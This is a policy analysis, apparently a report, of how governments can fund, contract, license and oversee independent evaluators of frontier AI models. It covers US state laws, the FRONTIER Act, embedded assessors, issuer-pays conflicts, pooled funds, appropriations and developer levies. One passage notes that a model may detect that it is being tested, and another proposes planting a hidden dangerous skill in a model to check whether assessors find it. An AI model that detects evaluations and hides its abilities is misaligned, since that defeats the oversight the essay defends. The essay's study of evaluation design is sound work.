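Adan and colleagues compared this with other African work. From more than 200 sources, they selected 12 evaluation projects dating from November 2022 to December 2025, including Kenya's part in the two joint exercises. For each project, they asked who decided what to test and who controlled the computing power, data, money and access to models. When African teams designed an evaluation but depended on others to run it, they were at most partly independent. This finding partly follows from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability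 to run and repeat a test. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result.

The finding about money is more useful to a government. All 12 projects relied on resources with an end date. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, needed support from five short-term sources. Another project tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits that OpenAI could have withdrawn, and several of the paper's co-authors worked for OpenAI. A standing institute needs its own computing power, permanent staff and a mandate of several years, and none of the projects documented having all three.

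A grant can pay for a good evaluation of one model. But if the developer updates the model after the grant has ended, somebody has to repeat the test, and the people who know how it works may have left. Even Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that the study rates as highly independent, depends on a grant being renewed. The rating reflects its control over the design, testing and publication of its work, not whether that work will continue.

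More computing power would not be enough. Sunbird's study used only about 20 hours on high-end processors. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona ran on a single consumer graphics card. The hospitals lacked the specialists and the authority to run it themselves, which take years of steady employment to build. Adan and colleagues therefore want donors to fund institutions for several years at a time. They also want each member of a joint exercise to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the testing.

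## Can a government buy the testing instead of building it?

Japan's institute had NEC and other companies build at least one of its testing tools, and a government can buy whole evaluations in the same way. A private firm can pay market salaries, which helps where civil-service pay keeps specialists away, and it can start as soon as both sides sign. Contracting doesn't solve the problem of access, because a contractor testing for the British government would need a developer's consent, just as the UK institute does.

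### Who chooses, pays and instructs the tester

People use the phrase "independent testing" for at least four arrangements. In three of them the developer normally picks its own assessor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who decides what to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | The government | The government | The government |
| Licensed IVO | The developer, from those the government has approved | The developer | The assessor, using methods the government has reviewed |
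| Audit required by law | The developer | The developer | The legislature |
| Invited assessor | The developer | Varies, often the developer | The developer and the assessor, by agreement |

The EU AI Office uses contractors to supplement its small safety team, and put out a tender for technical assistance with AI safety. A developer that dislikes a contractor's findings can't switch to another contractor, because the office does the hiring. But the contractor may also work for developers, or hope to, so the office needs to ask about this before it signs.

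The other three arrangements cost the taxpayer less, but they leave the assessor with a reason to keep the developer happy. Most of the recent American laws and bills only partly address that problem.

### What the state laws require

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, sets up a way to recognise IVOs. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designating an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. This deadline applies to the agency, though Kalkar and colleagues treat 2028 as the date by which would-be IVOs must be designated.

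This law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one may pay "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It might want the assessment partly for legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system was audited under a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier draft that would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards and more advanced safety standards for AI auditors to apply. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

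The other Californian law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A firm that tests whether a model can help somebody make a weapon would not have to register unless the test formed part of such an audit.

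AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on independence. Auditors may not examine their own work or have a financial interest that could impair their judgement. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a responsible role at the audited company in the matter under review. Their reports must list anything they could not assess and any important gaps in their access. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. Developers are the best-paying employers in the field, so the hope of a later job could influence an auditor as much as the audit fee.

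Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The top of that range is close to the US centre's entire budget, which is about an eighth of the UK institute's. The final scheme may be cheaper, and the agency can charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs.

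In July 2026, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires some AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the corresponding laws in California and New York do not require an audit.

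The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, mainly whether it has published a safety framework, followed it, and disclosed the risk assessments that the act requires. The auditor does not have to test the model. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following an unambitious framework, although critics could at least read the framework and point out that it is unambitious.

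The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The act requires auditors to be competent but doesn't set up a body to license them. A developer may restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises. It must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

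Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) takes effect on 1 October 2027 and requires the Department of Consumer Protection to pilot IVOs until 31 March 2031. The pilot is limited to five organisations, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The department must run it "within available appropriations", so the act does not promise any new money.

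Applicants in Connecticut propose which harms they will check for, what level of risk is acceptable, and how to measure it. This lets the state compare methods, which is sensible while nobody agrees on the best one. But officials who normally deal with consumer complaints will have to decide whether a private firm's definition of acceptable risk is sound.

Virginia has only ordered a study. The bill as introduced, described in the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026), would have had a state agency license IVOs. The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible. The state budget provides $25,000 for the work, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

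### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would require two kinds of outside check. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. The bill defines large developers as developers of frontier models with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years.

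Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safety work were adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. This would be much more useful than checking whether a company has followed its own rules.

Whether a company's precautions are adequate is also a strange question to give to a private firm. Under the bill, they are adequate if the expected benefits of the company's model outweigh the catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An assessor can measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen. But weighing a small chance of mass death against benefits to medicine and business is at least partly a political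 judgement.

The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold bad news. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

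These are strong reporting duties, but the developer would still choose the IVO. The bill's section on IVOs doesn't stop a developer from replacing one after a critical report, although the Under Secretary could add such a rule. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, but it would then depend on a handful of AI companies for its fees.

The bill gives IVOs one good reason not to be lenient, because they could lose their whole business. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where victims can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms could afford to take on the work without some protection,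 but this much leaves the loss of its licence as the main threat to a careless IVO, and that threat depends on how well officials use their power to revoke it.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, the barriers facing new firms, and any threats to their independence from the industry. Obernolte and the bill's other sponsors therefore appear to recognise that the market may not develop well by itself. The first report would probably come too early to be very informative. It is due a year after the bill becomes law, but the licensing rules alone could take six months, and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. If no firm with spare capacity ever got a licence, the duty to retain one would never begin.

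The bill would also displace state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill is meant to displace, so the Illinois audit might never take place. Both the bill and SB 315 cover only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A company that trained more efficiently could build a very capable model and stay below that threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, which could be a serious mistake.

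### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, while legislators were debating IVOs, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees. The agreements that followed give the evaluators more freedom to publish than an ordinary consultant has, but the companies kept some control.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Kalkar and colleagues count Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture among the evaluations that developers commission and pay for.

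OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's models at about two months, so customers might already be using the next model by the time a delayed report appeared.

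Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is fair on access. Staff who can talk to engineers and look at internal systems may learn how a company trains its models, which the UK institute's researchers do not learn. But a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank cannot choose who comes or when they leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to have it.

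Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's consent to see its next model, as the UK institute does. Burnham has proposed placing independent experts inside AI companies. A government could remove the need for consent by choosing those experts itself and legally requiring developers to give access, and the proposal would be much stronger with both conditions.

The American government has encouraged companies to hire auditors without choosing the auditors for them. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). These commitments put into practice a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

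Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for choosing auditors. Companies will therefore have to choose their auditors, and presumably agree on at least some of the terms, before they know what standards the auditors will apply, though they could revise the contracts later. Kalkar and colleagues call the accord self-regulation and warn that it could devalue independent verification. That criticism may be too harsh if the January standards are demanding and the auditors can report failures to someone other than their client.

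### What went wrong with credit ratings

In an issuer-pays arrangement, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. The name comes from credit rating, where the issuer of a debt usually pays a rating agency for its opinion on how likely the issuer is to repay.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities. Some of the mortgages were "subprime" loans, made to people who might not be able to repay them. The banks paid government-designated agencies to rate the securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings to decide what to buy. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost their value and investors stopped trusting the ratings.

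The agencies had a reason to be lenient, since a strict agency lost business. But shopping around makes wrong passes more likely even if every assessor is honest. Suppose an honest assessor wrongly passes an unsafe model one time in ten. If the assessors' mistakes are unrelated, a developer that tries three such assessors and publishes only the best result will get an unsafe model passed about 27% of the time.

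The bans on payment by result in Illinois and California would not prevent this, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result still wants to be hired again next year. The problem may be worse in AI than it was in finance because there are so few customers. An IVO with four very large developers as clients would lose roughly a quarter of its income if one of them left.

The best reply is that companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and that this system works tolerably well. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work, and barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar bar for IVOs, so that they cannot find a fault and then charge the developer to fix it. Close inspection can probably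 make issuer-pays acceptable, but it works better in accounting because inspectors can compare an audit with detailed and widely accepted rules, and AI evaluators have few such rules.

### Would a clearinghouse or a pooled fund remove the conflict?

Two proposals would take the choice of assessor away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would use an industry fee to accredit auditors, assign them to developers, and help new auditing firms enter the market. Developers could not shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors would gain nothing by pleasing a particular client.

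Because the fee would be opt-in, a developer could leave after a bad report, or threaten to, which would give the clearinghouse a reason to keep its members happy. The conflict of interest would move from the auditor to the body that assigns the auditors. This is less dangerous than the present arrangement, since a developer would have to leave the whole scheme to escape one auditor, and its customers might notice. But with only a few large developers, losing one or two could leave the clearinghouse short of money.

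The Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, and independent trustees must agree before anyone can end a member's contract. These arrangements protect individual members well, but the board cannot continue unless Meta tops up the trust.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their plan has two separately governed bodies. One decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and checks the quality of their work. The other, a fund administrator, collects money from companies, assigns an IVO to each evaluation and pays the IVO. Neither the companies nor the IVOs have a role in governing the fund.

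IVOs would compete for each evaluation by submitting plans that set out their questions, their methods and the access they needed. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject any technically inadequate plan before comparing prices. The developer could object to an assignment if it could document that the IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the qualifications. The administrator would pay the IVO as it reached agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence. The amount would not depend on what the IVO found, so it would not earn more for finding extra faults.

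Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. An IVO would know that someone else might check its results, a useful discipline that the clearinghouse should copy.

This plan removes the direct financial conflict more completely than the clearinghouse does, because a developer could not choose its assessor, withhold the fee or leave the scheme. Evaluators would still have friends at the developers and might hope to work there. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that financial conflicts are much easier to manage than shared beliefs about which risks matter. A developer could also make an evaluation difficult by answering questions slowly. The plan allows an IVO to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer cannot pass by withholding information.

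Speed may be a bigger problem. A new competition for every model would take up much of the two months before the next model. The administrator could instead assign an IVO to a developer for a fixed period and then rotate it, but it would have to accept that assessors and companies would get to know each other in the meantime.

The plan also has less precedent than the paper's list of models suggests. American companies pay a compulsory fee to the accounting oversight board, but the money funds the supervision of auditors, and the companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. The Health Effects Institute is a closer match. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund its research on air pollution, while separate committees oversee and review the projects. However, it studies a whole field and doesn't have to judge one company's product before a launch.

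Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses a simpler method. It can require an expert review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. An AI regulator could do the same without a pooled fund, but it would always have to appoint the reviewer itself. The authority sometimes lets the firm choose, which would bring back the original problem. How to divide the cost among developers is a separate question that depends on how any levy is designed.

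### Why the buyer still needs experts

All of these arrangements require somebody in government who can recognise good work. A ministry that asks only for "an evaluation of cyber risk" could receive little more than a run of a public benchmark. The contract has to specify the version of the model, the number of repeats, how much computing power the testers will use, and whether they will test the model with its safeguards switched off. It should also state who owns the tests afterwards. If the contractor keeps them, the government may have to hire the same firm again to find out whether the next model is more dangerous.

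Interpreting the result can be harder than writing the contract. When a contractor finds no dangerous ability, the model may be safe, or the contractor may have put too little into the test or failed to notice that the model had detected it. An official who has never run such an evaluation would struggle to tell which explanation is right.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic science, in which laboratories receive unlabelled test cases mixed in with their ordinary work. A government institute could do this by training a model with a hidden dangerous skill and seeing which assessors found it. This would measure competence far better than an application form, but the institute would need skilled staff to build the model.

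The new laws and bills require much of this judgement. Before licensing an IVO, the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have to find that every element of its plan was adequate, and later decide whether new technology had made its methods obsolete. The bill provides for panels of outside experts to advise on licences. It would also let the Under Secretary order a further assessment to check an earlier finding. A private IVO would normally carry out that assessment too, so an office without its own testers could end up relying on one contractor's opinion of another.

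A government that buys testing needs fewer experts than one that tests every model itself, but they have to be just as good. Contractors and developers will both try to recruit them, and a shortage of approved assessors would make this competition worse.

Britain may be in the best position to combine the two approaches. In 2025 its government published a roadmap for a private AI assurance market. The roadmap starts with a professional code of ethics and a skills framework rather than a licence. The UK institute could help that market grow, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri want, by publishing methods for private firms to use and repeating a sample of their evaluations. A separate body would decide who could practise. The institute would have to take some staff away from frontier models, but repeating one private evaluation in ten is far less work than doing all ten.

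## What does paying by appropriation do to an institute?

Governments need to pay expert staff whether they test AI models themselves or hire others to do it. The UK institute, the US centre and Japan's institute all depend on general taxation. This keeps developers out of the decision about how much to spend, but it makes each institute compete with everything else its government pays for. The US centre is the easiest case to follow, because Congress and the agencies publish much of the paperwork.

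### From a bill to a spending plan

After Congress authorises and appropriates money, an American agency still has to write a plan for spending it. The centre has so far had no authorising law of its own, but it received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but the Senate did not pass the bill that funds the Commerce Department until 15 January. Under the statement accompanying the bill, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST had to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for work through the centre.

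The first phrase sets a minimum and the second sets a maximum. NIST could have given the centre $4 million and still followed these instructions, as long as it spent the other $51 million on other AI work. The maximum also limits what NIST can do in an emergency. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, NIST presumably could not have moved another $5 million of its AI money to the centre without asking Congress.

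Congress did bar agencies from cutting or redirecting money for any programme listed in the statement without the approval of the appropriations committees. But it is hard to see how this protects the centre's budget when the statement gives no minimum for it.

People often leave out the words "up to". In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent House appropriators a letter from 26 organisations that described the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre. The letter asked for more money in 2027 but named no amount. A request to replace "up to" with "no less than" would have been a useful addition.

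The last step is the spending plan, which agencies had to submit within 45 days of the bill becoming law. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed that NIST's plan was still under review within the executive branch on 27 March, ten weeks after the Senate vote. By then almost half the fiscal year was over. A manager who is unsure of the year's budget until spring will hesitate to hire in the autumn.

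Agencies sometimes fail to spend money that Congress gives them. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern in Congress that science agencies are delaying, redirecting or not spending their money. The foundation campaigns for research funding, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but the Senate's bills for fiscal 2027 do contain new or stronger requirements to report on spending.

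### Where NIST's extra money went

Congress gave NIST about $1.85 billion for 2026, $690 million more than the year before. The breakdown that Gates and Szakal presented is less encouraging for a small testing centre housed at NIST than that total suggests (figures in the breakdown are in millions of dollars).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, requested by the president | 2026, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
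| NIST's own research | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 |
| Research projects named by Congress | 222.8 | 0 | 0 | 405.3 |
| Maintenance and repair of NIST's buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 |
| Construction projects named by Congress | 80.2 | 0 | 0 | 257.9 |
| Programmes for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,156.9 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 |

Earmarks, which are projects named by members of Congress, received $663.2 million, or 96% of the increase, while funding for NIST's own research fell by $13.3 million. The earmarks included the University of Kansas Cancer Center and a bio-design hub at an art college in Maryland, according to Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*. NIST passes this money on and can't use it to test AI models.

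The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* makes this hard to see. It presented $1.25 billion as money for research advances in AI and other fields, although about a third of it was for earmarks. The American Institute of Physics leaves earmarks out of most of the figures in its budget tracker, *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), and those figures are a better guide to what NIST can afford.

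The centre's funding was fairly safe in 2026. NIST planned to protect its work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, along with cybersecurity, communications networks and measurement services. It spread the cut over its other research. The centre therefore kept its money partly at the expense of other NIST researchers, who will probably argue for their own programmes next time.

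### Is the right amount $20 million or $100 million?

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would write the centre into law, authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million.

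Obernolte then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needs. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want the bill to lose support because of it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment. In July Obernolte told a hearing that the true figure would be "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more resources but did not endorse that sum.

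With $20 million, the US centre would have roughly a quarter of the UK institute's budget instead of an eighth, and with $100 million it would have somewhat more than the UK institute. A hundred people at the UK institute's pay ceiling would cost about $20 million a year, so the bill's $20 million could cover a British-sized technical team but would leave nothing for computing power or secure facilities.

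The amount also depends on the centre's duties. The centre would need much less money if it only tested a few models with their developers' consent than if it also had to license private assessors and check their work, as the draft Great American AI Act would require. Congress could settle the budget more easily if it first decided how many models the centre should test each year, and for which dangers.

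Obernolte offered and withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed the bill's limit of 15 experts on special pay. With $100 million but still only 15 such posts, the centre could buy plenty of computing power and hire contractors, but it would struggle to build a large team of its own.

The value of a $100 million authorisation would be political, since supporters could cite a figure that Congress had accepted, but the appropriations committees could still give the centre $10 million.

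### The budget for 2027

The administration has asked for less than Obernolte but much more than the centre has now. Its request would raise the centre's budget to $27 million in fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for the July hearing. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models and for promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". The request would also support 34 new posts for AI work at NIST.

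The request went to Congress in April, before the administration reportedly ordered the centre to stop publishing its capability reports. If Congress approves the $5 million, it should ask whether the centre will be allowed to do the publishing that the money is for.

The increase would come while other parts of NIST shrank. The request would cut NIST's spending on quantum technology by $28 million and on biotechnology by $19 million. Overall, NIST's own research would fall by about $115 million, or 14%. This could hurt the centre by leaving NIST with fewer specialists in measurement and biology to help it.

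The centre's recent move towards the White House is unlikely to give it a second source of money. Some of the centre's senior officials now reportedly answer to Kratsios's office, which has 33 posts and an annual budget of about $8 million. Kratsios can argue for the centre when the administration draws up its budget, but could not pay for the testing from the office's own funds.

Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by early December 2026. The House bill would give NIST $1 billion for research, but $274.6 million of that is for earmarks. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the remainder at $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026. The part of the bill on NIST doesn't mention the centre.

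The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill text on 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and gives no separate figure for the centre.

### Stopgaps and shutdowns

Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October, and the government has been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. A stopgap generally keeps agencies at their existing level of funding. Congress will most likely pass another, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), and the administration has reportedly suggested that it last until 31 March.

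By then, even if Congress agreed to the full $27 million, the centre would have six months of the fiscal year left to start using the increase. It could hardly have promised jobs to new testers before the money was certain. A stopgap can make exceptions for urgent needs. The White House has asked for some, including missile defence and fighting wildfires, but the centre isn't among the priorities that Trapnell names.

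If Congress misses the deadline, the government partly shuts down. Under the Antideficiency Act, an agency without funding must suspend nonessential operations and send some staff home, while others work without immediate pay. Officials might well decide that testing a dangerous model is essential. The testers would then have to work without immediate pay while AI companies were trying to hire them.

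Neither of the two shutdowns in 2026 appears to have affected NIST, because Congress had already passed the Commerce Department's appropriations bill. The second, from 14 February to 30 April, was limited to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. CISA has a part in the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, and another shutdown that long would outlast two of the order's 30-day periods of access.

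Money left over from earlier years could soften the effect. The House's 2027 bill would let NIST carry over unspent research money indefinitely. But a centre with $10 million a year is unlikely to have much left over. Agencies that can keep and spend their own fees without a new appropriation are less exposed to this problem.

### Britain's four-year plan

Britain plans its institute's funding further ahead. In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a plan running to 2029/30 that budgets £66 million for the UK institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that. Parliament still approves government spending annually, but a director who expects £240 million over the four years from 2026/27 can sign longer contracts for staff and computing power than one waiting for stopgap funding to expire.

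The plan does not guarantee the money. The department describes its figures as a guide, and it can move money between years or take it away from work that isn't delivering what ministers expected. According to a footnote, the institute's funding is to "maintain current operations", which means the department planned for the institute to stay about the same size until 2030.

Inflation will reduce what the money buys. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27:

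£60 million ÷ 1.02³ ≈ £56.5 million

If the institute's costs rose by 5% a year, the figure would be about £51.8 million. A rise that fast is quite possible, because the institute competes with AI companies for staff and needs more computing power for each generation of models. The loss is even larger when measured from the institute's 2025/26 budget of £66 million. At 2% inflation, its 2029/30 budget will be worth 16% less than that.

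The same plan raises the research funder ARIA's budget from £184 million to £400 million over the period, and the department promised to look for chances to give ARIA more. Of the nine organisations and programmes listed, only the institute and Britain's contributions to EU programmes have smaller budgets in 2029/30 than in 2025/26.

Ministers also published the plan about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and almost a year before the institute had to repair its most dangerous cyber tests, and both events made the institute's work more urgent. Ministers may have added money since, but a comparison that ABC News published in November 2026 suggests that the budget hadn't changed much. It put the budget at eight times the US centre's $10 million, which is $80 million, or roughly £60 million.

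A long settlement therefore does more to protect the institute from sudden cuts than to help it grow. Britain could keep the £60 million as a minimum and decide each year whether to add to it, based on the number of models that need testing. The institute could then grow without having to justify its existence every autumn.

### What the public gets for its money

The best argument for appropriation is that a developer embarrassed by the institute can't cut its budget by refusing to pay. Companies can still lobby over the budget. OpenAI has asked for more money for the US centre, and the signatories of the April letter included the software company Workday and a software trade association. A company can also ask Congress for a cut, but it has to persuade elected politicians, and its request may become public.

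Appropriation also gives legislators a reason to ask questions. Members of Congress asked in August why the centre had stopped publishing, and the hearing on the 2027 request let them question Kratsios about its resources. They could also make part of the money conditional on publishing a summary of each evaluation. This would put some pressure on the administration without giving Congress control over the findings.

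Political retaliation is the most obvious danger. An administration that dislikes a finding can propose a smaller budget, and the staff know this before they write the report. There is no public evidence that anyone has cut the US centre's budget for this reason. It has stayed at $10 million under presidents of both parties, and the clearest political pressure has been on the centre's leadership and its freedom to publish. But a government that wants a weaker institute can get one without a cut, by leaving the budget unchanged while models become more expensive to test.

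President Trump's 2026 budget request would have cut NIST's total budget by 28% and its research by $150 million, but Congress rejected most of those cuts. An American agency can survive a hostile president if it has supporters on the appropriations committees. The UK institute has less protection of this kind because the ministers who set its budget normally command a majority in the House of Commons.

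Slow growth is a more certain problem than retaliation. In March 2026 NIST was waiting for approval of its 2026 spending plan while the White House considered its 2027 request, and the administration was starting work on the budget for 2028. A manager who discovered a new need that spring, too late for the 2027 request, would normally have had to wait until at least October 2027 for the money. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so each could have released about nine more by then.

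Competition from other programmes makes the wait longer, although the centre's needs are tiny by federal standards. In November 2026 the administration raised its request for modernising air traffic control from $30.1 billion to $50.1 billion within five days. The increase is two thousand times the centre's annual budget. Congress could easily afford $100 million for testing AI, but somebody has to make the centre a priority when the committees are dividing up the money, and a small office with an acting director is badly placed to do that.

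## Could a levy on AI developers pay for it?

A compulsory levy on developers would spare the institute from competing for public money every year. Governments already fund the supervision of auditors, banks and online platforms this way, so there is plenty of experience to draw on. An important difference with AI is that a handful of companies would pay almost the whole bill.

### From a budget to a bill

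A government first sets the institute's budget. Suppose it chooses $100 million a year, the figure Obernolte suggested for the US centre. It then defines which companies must pay. It could borrow the thresholds in Illinois's audit law, which include $500 million in revenue. Suppose three developers qualify, with revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion.

Next, the government chooses a base, the quantity that determines how the companies split the bill. If the base is revenue, the rate is the budget divided by the revenue of the whole class:

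$100 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.1%

Each developer then pays 0.1% of its own revenue.

| | Revenue | Bill with three payers | Bill after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $60 billion | $60 million | none |
| Developer B | $30 billion | $30 million | $75 million |
| Developer C | $10 billion | $10 million | $25 million |
| Rate | | 0.1% | 0.25% |

Developer A might leave the class by no longer selling in the country, or by moving its model training into a separate company below the threshold. B and C would then pay two and a half times as much to make up the full $100 million, although nothing about them had changed. The government could hold the rate at 0.1%, but the institute would collect only $40 million. A ceiling of 0.15% would raise $60 million, and taxpayers would cover the other $40 million. The legislature should choose between these options in advance, because otherwise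 it will have to debate them when the institute is already short of money.

How the levy applies at the threshold also matters. If a developer that passed $500 million in revenue owed 0.1% of all its revenue, one with $499 million would owe nothing and one with $501 million would owe $501,000. If the levy applied only to revenue above $500 million, the second developer would owe $1,000 and would have little reason to keep its reported revenue below the threshold.

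Finally, the institute has to collect the money, preferably before the year begins, and someone else has to approve its budget. If the institute approved its own budget, developers would reasonably suspect that it had little reason to economise.

### Three levies already in use

The US audit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), calls its levy an accounting support fee. Most of its money comes from the companies whose auditors it supervises. PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* explains that companies generally pay if their shares are worth more than $75 million on the US market. The threshold for investment companies is $500 million, and stockbrokers pay under a separate rule. A listed company's share of the bill depends on its share of the total market value of the companies that pay:

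company's charge = total charge for listed companies × company's market value ÷ market value of all payers

The PCAOB's levy for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which listed companies owe $280.3 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). A company with 1% of listed companies' total market value would owe about $2.8 million, and failing to pay is against the law.

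The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, approves the budget and levy of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows that a body funded by a levy is still exposed to politics. The government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 delayed the SEC's response to the draft budget. The White House budget office also decided that automatic federal spending cuts applied to the PCAOB, which had to hold back $20.6 million for 2026 even though its money doesn't come from general taxation.

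The 2026 levy is 18.4% below the $374.9 million that the SEC (2024) approved for 2025. The PCAOB has also been at risk. According to *Private Sector* (Gnanarajah, 2025), the House passed a version of the 2025 budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's functions into the SEC, but the final law left this out.

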